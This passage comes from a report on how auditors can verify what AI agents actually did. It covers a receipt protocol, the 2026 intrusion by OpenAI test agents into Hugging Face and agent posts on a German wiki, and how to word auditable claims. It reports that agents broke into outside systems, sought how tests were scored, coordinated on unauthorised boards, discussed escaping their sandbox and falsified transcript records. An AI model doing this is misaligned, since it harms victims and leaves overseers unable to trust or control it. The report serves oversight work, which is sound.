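Sello moves the signature to the service that receives the agent's request. Suppose the firm pays a hosting company to run its refund agent, and the agent asks an outside payment service to refund £40. The hosting company is the operator, and the firm is the principal, which Figuera calls the owner. Sello is meant to give the firm a record that the hosting company cannot forge.

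1. *Token check.* The agent presents an authorization token, and the payment service checks the issuer's signature on it. The token contains the firm's public encryption key, which the hosting company cannot replace without invalidating that signature.
2. *Action.* The service makes the refund or refuses it.
3. *Receipt.* The service notes the type of action, hashes of the request and the response, the time, and whether the result was success, an error or a refusal.
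4. *Encryption and signature.* The service encrypts the receipt with the firm's key, so that only the firm can read it, and signs the encrypted version with its own key.
5. *Publication.* The service submits the receipt to a public transparency log, which returns proof that it has added the entry.
6. *Retrieval.* The firm computes a hash of the token and searches the log for it. It checks the log's proof and the service's signature, then decrypts the receipt.

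The firm can then reconcile the receipts with the agent's log. If a refund in the log has no receipt, the agent may have invented the refund, or the service may have failed to publish the receipt.

The encryption makes a public log possible, but it limits who can use the evidence. A customer who disputes the refund cannot open the receipt without the firm's cooperation. If the firm loses its private key, nobody can read the old receipts. Figuera suggests also encrypting receipts for a regulator, but has not built this.

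The standard receipt contains only a hash of the request, so the firm needs a copy of the request to check whether the amount was £40, unless the service adds the amount in an optional field. As with other success messages, "success" may mean only that the payment service accepted the refund.

Creating a receipt takes a median of about 0.45 milliseconds of processing time, and checking one takes about 0.28 milliseconds. Figuera estimates that an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Each signed receipt is 467 bytes long, whatever the size of the request. These tests used a simulated log on a laptop and did not include the time needed to reach a public log. A service can reply to the agent first and submit the receipt later, so this time need not delay the refund. But if the service crashes in between, the receipt might never reach the log.

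### Where Sello fails

No service issues a receipt when the agent acts without calling a participating service, for example by deleting a file on its own machine or using a website that has not adopted Sello. An empty log could therefore mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted elsewhere. Figuera suggests that selected services could publish a signal at regular intervals during a session, so that a missing signal would be suspicious. However, an operator could block these signals too, and the current version of Sello does not include them. The log's search results may also be incomplete, as with any transparency log.

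If the payment service and the hosting company *collude*, they can produce a validly signed receipt for a refund that never happened. Sello assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest. A second service involved in the same task may then have no matching receipt, which would make the first receipt suspicious. The customer's bank statement would be a better test of the refund, because the bank does not need to have adopted Sello.

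A dishonest service can also *replay* an old event by encrypting and signing its details again. The new encrypted file differs from the old one, so the owner cannot detect the copy by comparing them. Figuera's rule treats receipts as one event if they have the same signer, token, action type and hashes, and the same time to the nearest second. This catches a simple repeat, but the service writes the time itself and can avoid detection by changing it. The rule could also merge two genuine £40 refunds made within one second if their requests and responses were identical. The payment ledger can settle both cases if it gives each refund its own identifier.

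The largest obstacle is adoption. Figuera says that no services had adopted Sello and that they had no reason to, since neither the law nor their customers required receipts. This might change if a regulator required receipts in a specified format, if a payment network settled agents' transactions only when the service issued receipts, or if customers paid more for services that provided them. Payment networks seem the most promising of the three, because services would have to issue receipts to get paid.

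For now, auditors will mostly have to rely on records that outside services already keep for their own reasons, such as bank statements and delivery logs. These records usually aren't linked to the agent's token or grant, but the auditor can often get them without anyone adopting a new protocol.

### What outsiders can confirm about different actions

The five conditions give different results for different kinds of action.

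| Action | Who could verify it | What they could confirm | Hardest condition to meet | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The mail gateway and the recipient's mail server | The recipient, attachment and time of delivery | Tying the message to the agent if people share its account | Whether anyone read it |
| Bank payment | The bank and the payee's bank | The amount, payee, date and any reversal | Tying the payment to the agent or a grant | Whether the firm owed the money |
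| Database change | The database's host, if another team or company runs it | The account, the time and, with detailed logging, the old and new values | Recording the exact change | Which user's request led to it |
| Code merge | The code-hosting service | The exact changes, the account and the time | Covering effects outside the repository | What the agent's tests did before the merge |
| Local file deletion | Whoever runs a recorder in the operating system, or a backup service | Which program deleted the file, or what it contained at the last backup | Having the effect pass through an outside party | Whether the computer's administrator altered the record |
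| Data read | The host of the data | Which file the account opened, and when | Completeness, because nobody may log reads of a copy | Whether the model used the content or passed it on |
| Physical action | The person who receives the result, or the owner of a separate camera | That an object moved or arrived | Completeness, because a camera covers only part of the scene | Which command caused the movement |

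A bank payment comes closest to meeting all five conditions. The money cannot leave the account without the bank, which records the amount and payee, and the account holder can request a statement. Identity is the weak point if the agent shares a login with employees. Giving the agent its own login would help, and so would having the bank itself collect the approval for each payment.

The recipient of an email can sometimes provide better evidence than the firm expects. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM, and the signature stays with the delivered message. If the firm denies sending the email, the recipient can use the signature to show that the message came from a server with the firm's key. The signature does not show whether alvarez, the agent or someone else using the account wrote the message.

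*When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that a web page can display outdated or manipulated content. To verify a database change made through a web page, the checker may therefore need direct access to the system that holds the record. For a booking, the checker would compare the proposed purchase with the service's own price, inventory and policy rather than with the agent's summary.

A code-hosting service keeps an unusually detailed record because it stores every changed line. But anyone can put any author's name on a change in Git, the most common system for tracking code, so the service's record of which account uploaded the change is better evidence of who made it. Review at the merge may also come too late. *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes that an agent's tests may already have called outside services by then, or one of its commands may have exposed a secret. The agent also usually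 runs the repository's own tests, so an independent check may need tests that the agent cannot edit.

Local deletions are much harder to verify, since a file can disappear without any message leaving the computer. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a recorder for agents on shared high-performance computers. It monitors requests to the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls access to files, and a central verifier keeps the ledger. An agent that cannot alter the kernel would struggle to avoid this recorder, but an administrator might still be able to turn it off. On a personal laptop, the user may be the administrator, and an outside backup might be the only independent evidence that the file existed.

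The only detailed record of a physical action may come from the machine that performed it. Suppose an agent directs a warehouse robot to load a pallet onto a lorry. The robot's position log and camera belong to the operator. The lorry driver can confirm that the pallet arrived and say whether it looked damaged, but not whether the robot dropped it on the way.

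## The Hugging Face and German wiki incidents as tests of the evidence

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, researchers reported that agents, probably also OpenAI's, had left thousands of messages on a little-used German wiki. Investigators could eventually compare records of the break-in from Hugging Face, OpenAI and a computer that belonged to neither, but for the wiki they had little more than its public edit history.

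### What Hugging Face could establish alone

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system and mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could say which kinds of data and credentials the intruder had reached, but not which model was behind the agents. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses were wrong, since the agents came from OpenAI's test environment and most ran on an unreleased research model.

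A fuller timeline followed on 28 July, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) linked to it the same day. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's main figures, about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from the agents' logs on an outside computer that the agents had taken over. It retrieved some of those logs while stopping the intrusion, then matched actions with its own platform logs, which had not recorded all of them.

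The figure of 17,600 is therefore a count of recovered actions, and the true number may be higher. Hugging Face's logs can confirm the actions that touched its systems, but the evidence for the rest is a log from a computer that the agents fully controlled.

Hugging Face seems to have revised the timeline after publishing it, because two quotations of it differ. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes a version in which the only customer content accessed was a set of test solutions stored in five datasets. Schneier quotes a version in which the names and files of the five datasets "suggest a connection" to the tests. The second wording is more careful because it separates what the company observed (access to five datasets) from what it inferred about their content.

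### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, which according to Fortune (2026) runs to 37 pages. OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wants to know whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face |
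| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and contacts Hugging Face again |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its agents' involvement |

On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because an intruder had taken them. Its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the outside storage account. These items served as correlation identifiers, although nobody had created them for that purpose. The server name alone might have had an innocent explanation, since OpenAI was a customer. It is much harder to explain innocently why OpenAI's agents had stored credentials that Hugging Face knew were stolen.

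Only OpenAI could supply some facts, such as which models ran, which safeguards were switched off, and what had happened earlier in its research systems. OpenAI reports that its agents had been leaving each other messages since May. It also reports that on 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI had little reason to invent an admission like this, but outsiders have only its word that the report includes every such warning.

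### The review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also invited two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. Their main sources were about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. In the passages that Schneier quotes from its timeline, Hugging Face refers to "the agent" in the singular.

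The reviewers did not take it for granted that they had all the relevant transcripts. They tested this by reconciling the two sources:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from the board.
2. They searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each message.
3. They treated messages without an author as a sign of missing transcripts.

At first the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of the 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the reviewers could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the original set of transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then provided a broader set, selected by searching for any agent that had used the board. With that set, the reviewers found both the author and the exact action for 93 of 100 messages, and a likely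 author for six more.

METR concludes that the agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Finding 99 matches in a sample of 100 doesn't quite support "well over", because that result is also compatible with a true share of about 95%. Some transcripts also lack part of an agent's activity, so METR estimates that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity. The test can't detect any agent that joined the attack without using the board, because both the sample and the final set of transcripts depend on the board.

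The board is also an imperfect standard for comparison. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The reviewers found no successful deletions or edits and considered them unlikely, but could not rule them out.

#### Transcripts as evidence

METR found that agents had falsified some of the records in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. The falsifications it noticed were small and obvious, but more skilful ones might have escaped its search. The case for ranking a harness's record above the agent's own account depends on the agent being unable to influence what the harness records, so this finding weakens it. A transcript from such a run is still good evidence of what the model proposed, but it is weaker evidence of what the tools then did. An auditor needs the target system's records to establish that. Hugging Face's logs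 can provide this evidence for the break-in, but there is no comparable outside record of what the agents did within OpenAI's systems.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within its limits of time and computing power. The reviewers estimated them from tool outputs that happened to include the time. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the others. In about 139,000 such tests, the typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was wrong by about nine hours. These estimates are good enough to put the main events of a day in order, but not to settle whether alvarez withdrew a grant two seconds before an email left.

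Most transcripts were too long for the reviewers to read in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It once overlooked a large amount of data and once invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the model had deliberately misled it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another developer, because commercial models had refused to process the attack material. This choice also made its analysis more independent in method. It would have been sensible for METR to have a second developer's model check its most important findings.

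### Where the accounts agree and where they differ

| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| When were agents inside Hugging Face's systems? | For about two and a half days | From 11 to 13 July | From early on 11 July to 13 July |
| Which models ran? | Unknown on 16 July | Mainly an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved | About 95% and 5% of the agents |
| What did the agents want? | To steal the test solutions | To solve the test tasks | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
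| How many Hugging Face credentials did an agent find on 10 July? | Not given | 14 | Two that worked |

The end of the attack is well supported by records from both the victim and the operator. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR found that agents in the operator's transcripts noticed around then that their credentials no longer worked.

Agreement on technical details is weaker evidence, because the three reports are not fully independent. METR took some details of the attack from Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines, and OpenAI's report draws partly on METR's work, so a detail that appears in all three reports may come from a single source. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was not part of their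 task.

METR's account of the agents' motives is probably better than Hugging Face's. Hugging Face had to infer the agents' aims from their actions, and it presented its conclusion as a belief. METR could read the agents' reasoning and found that many were already convinced their tasks were impossible, so they were less interested in finding legitimate solutions. But this is only the agents' stated reasoning, and METR could not rerun the main model to test it.

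The two figures for credentials may count different things. OpenAI says that an agent found 14 and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, while METR says that it quickly found two working ones. Neither report explains the difference. Hugging Face could probably resolve this by checking which credentials were valid on 10 July.

### Access on the operator's terms

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The review period excluded the agents' first message boards in May and their activity in OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, which continued until at least 19 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and whether the agents had attacked other targets. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of all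 these matters.

The original plan allowed only two days on site. After the first visit, the reviewers proposed a broader request for data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without the data because collecting it would have taken much longer. It provided most of the data only after the second visit, when the tests had shown how much was missing. OpenAI deserves credit for this, and METR calls its openness a strong precedent. But if OpenAI had refused, the reviewers would have had to publish conclusions based on about 30% of the relevant activity, and they would not have discovered that agents had successfully falsified some of their records.

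The Decoder summarises the access that METR thinks a thorough independent investigation needs. The review met only part of that standard:

| Access needed | What the reviewers got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | A nearly complete set for one week, on the third visit |
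| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

The first gap matters most for explaining the incident. OpenAI had deactivated the research model and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented anyone from rerunning an agent's decision with, for example, the message board removed. The reviewers could therefore show that agents read messages about the attack and then joined it, but could not measure how many would have attacked Hugging Face without reading them.

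OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, apart from the removals it discloses in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but a false statement would put METR's reputation at risk.

The reviewers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. METR also says that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of its decisions during drafting and redaction. It still stands by its conclusions. Those about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July have the best support, because the reviewers could compare the transcripts with the board. The review should not be read as a verdict on how OpenAI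 handled the incident.

### What the German wiki's edit history showed

Investigating the wiki did not require OpenAI's permission. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. Reuters reports that in late August they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit.

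The edit history is an outside record of what the agents posted and when, because the wiki's server wrote it. Willison's timeline begins on 24 May, peaks with about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and ends with a burst on 1 and 2 July. A reader can use these dates, which span less than six weeks, to correct Fortune's report that the activity lasted roughly two months.

The totals vary too. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives nearly 17,000 identified agent edits and about 18,000 posts. The reports may be counting different things. Anyone with a copy of the history can recount, but the history may be incomplete because a moderator deleted pages while the agents were still posting.

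The researchers' conclusions about who was behind the edits are less certain than the edits themselves:

| Observation | Inference | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The posts shared test answers and ways around restrictions | Agents wrote them during a test | Transcripts of the runs |
| Posters called themselves OpenAI agents, and 98.5% of the identified edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud | The agents belonged to OpenAI | Records from Microsoft or OpenAI that link the addresses to a customer |
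| The posts appeared under 3,700 self-given names | A very large number of agents took part | Transcripts that match names to runs |
| Activity fell to zero on 22 June | OpenAI shut the agents down | OpenAI's record of the shutdown |

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports the number of names and describes the testing as likely rather than certain. A name proves little, since anyone can type "OpenAI" into a wiki, and one agent can use several names. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many other companies. Together, the clues make OpenAI the most likely source. METR's review adds some support, because OpenAI researchers told the reviewers that the models in the Hugging Face case had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. But METR also mentions such boards in incidents with other companies' agents.

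TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reports that a spokesperson at first would not say whether the agents were OpenAI's, and pointed out that the company had not been able to review the findings before publication. Reuters quotes a spokesperson as saying that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face. That statement suggests that OpenAI knew something about the activity, but it doesn't identify a model.

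Even if the agents were OpenAI's, the edit history cannot show which models ran or on whose instruction. An edit would look the same whether the agent had been told to use the wiki, had copied another agent's idea or had found the site by itself. Messages between agents are also easy to misread without the transcripts. In the Hugging Face case, the reviewers thought one term on the board meant a phase of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

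Investigators also could not tell from the wiki how far the activity extended. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites after the first report. Reuters later described at least ten more, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008. Each discovery proves that somebody posted on that site, but however many sites are found, others may remain. To establish that the list is complete, investigators would need the operator's logs of outgoing traffic, which OpenAI can withhold unless a law requires it to disclose them.

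## How to word an assurance claim

Operators often make general statements about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this statement because it doesn't specify which emails it covers, what counts as approval, what period it applies to, or whose records would settle a dispute.

Zhao calls a claim *auditable* when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

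- *Policy and version.* The rule must be a particular text, in this case version 3 of P-7.
- *Actions and period.* Here these are the emails with an attachment that the document agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026.
- *Obtainable records with named writers.* Here these are the agent log, the authorization server's grant log and the mail gateway's delivery log. The auditor must be able to get all three.
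- *Decision rule.* This states which findings would support the claim, which would contradict it, and which would leave it undecided.

The firm's claim then becomes "Every email with an attachment that the document agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3."

Agreeing on all four in advance keeps the firm and the auditor from reinterpreting the rule later. Otherwise, once the auditor finds email tx-23, the firm may argue that it always meant a click to count as approval, or the auditor may add a requirement.

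An auditable claim may still be undecidable, for example if the firm has lost the grant log. "Our agent is safe" does not meet the definition of an auditable claim, whatever records the firm has kept. Zhao has not tested whether auditors who follow this method reach more accurate verdicts, so the case for it rests on argument and an invented example.

### Criteria and levels of assurance

Zhao adapted the definition from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner gathers evidence, compares the subject matter with *criteria*, and gives a conclusion meant to increase other people's confidence in a statement. In the email example, P-7 supplies the criteria, the March emails are the subject matter, and the three logs are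 the evidence. Before accepting the work, the practitioner must ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence can be obtained.

Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The agent emails documents responsibly" is not reliable, because two auditors could disagree about whether the same email meets it. P-7 is more reliable, but it does not cover the text of the message, so it is not complete for a client who worries about confidential information. A rule that counted only the emails in the agent's own log would not be neutral, since it would favour a firm whose log had gaps.

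The standard distinguishes two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion, such as "In our opinion, the March emails met P-7 in all material respects." For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and gives a conclusion such as "Based on our procedures, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the March emails did not meet P-7." Readers can easily mistake the second wording for the stronger opinion, so they should check which procedures the practitioner carried out.

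Neither level of assurance supports the word "every", because both concern *material* misstatements, roughly those that could influence the reader's decisions. A practitioner might treat one unapproved email among 10,000 as immaterial and give a clean opinion, but that email would still contradict the claim that a person approved every email. Zhao leaves aside materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, and does not present the verdicts as assurance opinions.

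The IAASB also counts omissions as misstatements, so a list of March emails that leaves one out is misstated even if every entry is correct. If the practitioner cannot obtain either level of assurance and a qualified conclusion would not be enough for the readers, the standard requires them to disclaim a conclusion or withdraw from the engagement.

### Five loose claims and their narrower versions

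| Loose claim | Checkable version | What the checkable version leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Every action is logged." | Every email that the gateway delivered for the agent in March 2026 has an entry in the agent log with the same recipient and attachment hash. | Uploads, file reads and anything else that did not pass through the gateway |
| "A person approves every external message." | For every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March, the grant log shows that a signed-in person had approved that recipient and file before delivery. | Emails without attachments, the message text, and what the approver understood |
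| "Our logs are tamper-proof." | The March agent log matches the hourly checkpoints that an outside auditor received. | Changes made before the next checkpoint, false entries, and actions that nobody logged |
| "The agent follows policy." | According to the file server's access log, the agent's account opened no file outside folder A in March. | Copies stored elsewhere, every other rule in the policy, and rules about meaning |
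| "The outcome was verified." | On 14 March, the finance team found exactly one £40 payment for refund R-77 in the bank's records, and no reversal. | Whether the firm owed £40, and any reversal after 14 March |

The word "action" makes the logging claim much too broad. A firm that wants to keep the broad wording needs a list of the kinds of external action its agent can take and, for each kind, a record that the agent's side does not write. If no such record exists for uploads, for example, the firm should state that the claim excludes them.

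No record can show that a log is "tamper-proof", meaning that nobody could have changed it. A matching checkpoint shows at most that nobody has changed the log.

A program can check some rules in a policy, but others need judgement, and a single claim about the whole policy hides this difference. If the firm makes a separate claim for each rule, it can report a full comparison of records for some rules and a review by people for others.

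Zhao gives another example that many buyers would not think to question: "The deployed agent is the one we documented." To check it, an auditor needs a record from each run of the versions of the model, the tool definitions and controls such as the approval step. Somebody may have switched off the approval step even if the model matches the documentation.

### What "verified" should name

A firm may write "verified" whether an agent reread its own work or a bank confirmed a payment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that the system that performed an action may also generate the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence that justify it. A firm that claims verification should therefore name the verifier and state what evidence it used, how separate it was from whoever acted, and what rule it followed for when to stop checking.

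For the refund, the verifier is the finance team and its evidence is the bank's records. The team does not run the agent, but it works for the same firm, and a customer in a dispute would want to know that.

The stopping rule states when the check takes place, how many times the verifier may repeat it, and what ends it. Without one, a verifier can keep repeating the check until it passes. Suppose a check wrongly passes a failed refund 10% of the time, and errors are independent across attempts. If the verifier may run the check up to ten times and stop at the first pass, the chance of a false "verified" is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The firm could avoid this increase by allowing only one check, on a fixed day, and reporting the result whatever it is.

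### Claims about design, operation, actions, outcomes and the future

Claims about agents also differ in what they are about, and evidence for one type often does not support another:

- *Design:* "The gateway is set to reject any email without a grant." The settings and a test can support this.
- *Operation over a period:* "The gateway rejected every such email in March." This needs records for the whole month, including any time when the rule was off.
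- *One action:* "Alvarez approved tx-19 before it left." A few matching records can be enough.
- *Outcome:* "The lawyer received the signed contract." This needs evidence from the recipient's side.
- *Future safety:* "The agent will not leak documents." Past records are relevant, but they cannot settle this without an argument that the future will resemble the past.

An evaluation score describes past performance, but firms are tempted to use it to make claims about the future. Zhao reran a set of rules that flag agents with more privileges than their tasks need. The rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while flagging every agent scored 0.601. Across the six data sources, the rules' scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and flagging every agent did slightly better on two of them. A careful claim would name the version tested and give the result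 for each source next to that baseline. It would still not show that the rules work on a new deployment.

Claims about the safety of whole AI models are even harder to word. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

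Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) partly follows this structure. It divides its argument about misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, into eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. A reviewer can accept one and reject the other, which is an improvement on a single claim that the models are safe. But no log could show whether threat modelling is sufficient the way a grant log can show whether alvarez approved an email.

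### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Reviewers can agree with a conclusion and still find the evidence for it inadequate. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the August argument. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

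If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that conclusion weakens with each more capable model. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this. A claim about future safety should therefore state which models it covers, on what date, and what the conclusion depends on. The review was also limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

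METR (2026) had separated the two questions even more clearly in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR criticised the small sample and framing of a survey on the model's use, which was part of the evidence, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

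A reviewer can also accept one claim and doubt a similar one. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. "The risk is low" and "the models are below the threshold" therefore need separate evidence.

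Some of METR's work meets the requirement of obtainable records only for METR itself. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the omitted information because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers advance faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anyone making a claim that relies on such evidence should say who was able to examine it.

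### What a random sample can show

A program can compare every email in March with the grant log, but some rules need a person's judgement, and nobody can read a million emails. An auditor can then check a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of all the emails break the rule and the auditor picks n at random. If the total is much larger than n, the chance that all n comply is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

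(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For all but very small samples, this is close to 3/n.

| Emails checked, all compliant | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations this would allow among a million emails |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |

If 300 sampled emails all follow the rule, the auditor can say that a sample this clean would come up less than 5% of the time if more than about 1% of all the emails broke it. This is useful evidence of a low violation rate, but no sample, however large, supports the claim that "every" email followed the rule. If one of a million emails breaks the rule, a sample of 3,000 will miss it 99.7% of the time. Only checking all the emails can rule out a violation. A single violation in the sample is enough to contradict "every", but the auditor could still report a rate. With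 one violation in 300, the upper bound on that rate would be about 1.6%.

The formula also assumes that the auditor draws each email independently. If the auditor picks three of the agent's runs and reads 100 emails from each, the sample contains far less information than 300 separate draws, because one faulty run could have produced many violations. The bound applies only to the period sampled, so finding no violations in March does not limit the rate in April, after a model update.

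#### The list must be complete first

A sample can only include emails that are on the list it is drawn from. Suppose the agent log contains 1,000 emails that all comply and omits 50 that all break the rule. A sample of 300 from the log will never include a violation, so the auditor would infer a violation rate below 1%, although the true rate is 50 in 1,050, or 4.8%. The auditor should therefore reconcile the agent log with the gateway's records before drawing the sample, or draw it from the gateway's list.

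Anthropic ran into this problem when it looked for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed the model could have had internet access. The scan found three incidents, but the AI agent's search used for it missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in them. Reading the original transcripts more carefully would not have uncovered the fourth incident, because it was not among them.

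Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This result is much stronger than the earlier search's, but it still depends on the scan flagging the right transcripts and on Claude judging them correctly.

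### Claims that are true but misleading

Narrow wording can hide a problem. The firm's claim about P-7 would be true even if the agent had pasted confidential material into emails without attachments. The firm might also have chosen March because it knew approvals had failed in April. A customer who reads "independently checked" on the firm's website may assume the check covered all email all year. One could object that the auditable claim lets the firm avoid what customers care about, which the loose claim at least addresses.

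The loose claim has the same gaps in its evidence, though, and they are harder to see. A customer who reads "with an attachment" and "in March 2026" can ask about other emails and other months. This reply works only if the customer sees the full wording, so a firm should not shorten the claim to a badge or headline. Zhao advises operators to keep the completed worksheet with the public claim. The worksheet contains the original statement, the narrower version, the gaps in the records, and questions that no available record can answer.

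The objection is stronger when a firm chooses the scope to avoid a known failure, because even the full wording does not reveal why the firm chose March. The test of suitable criteria helps here, because criteria are incomplete if they omit something readers need to know. A buyer can also insist on choosing the month after it has ended. The firm then has to keep its approvals and records in order all year, because it does not know which month the auditor will check.

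## When records support a claim, contradict it or leave it undecided

Once a claim names its policy, period, records and decision rule, an auditor can apply the rule to whatever records have survived. For a claim that every action of some kind met a policy, Zhao allows three verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
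- *Supported*: the evidence shows that the records include every action covered by the claim, and each of these actions complied.
- *Undecidable*: the records establish neither of these. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

"Undecidable" describes the available records. The email itself either met P-7 or didn't, and a record that turns up later may show which.

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) uses a similar division, treating an audit log as a set of statements that are each true, false or unknown. Its algorithm checks as much of a privacy rule as the log allows and returns the rest as a shorter rule, which can be checked later against a fuller log or by a person. If the rule concerns "every" message, the shorter rule always includes a clause requiring the original rule to hold for any message not yet considered.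 Similarly, an auditor who has checked every email in a log must still leave open whether the rule holds for emails missing from the log.

Garg and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a log can be incomplete. Applied to emails, they look like this:

| Kind of gap | Example | What could fill it |
|---|---|---|
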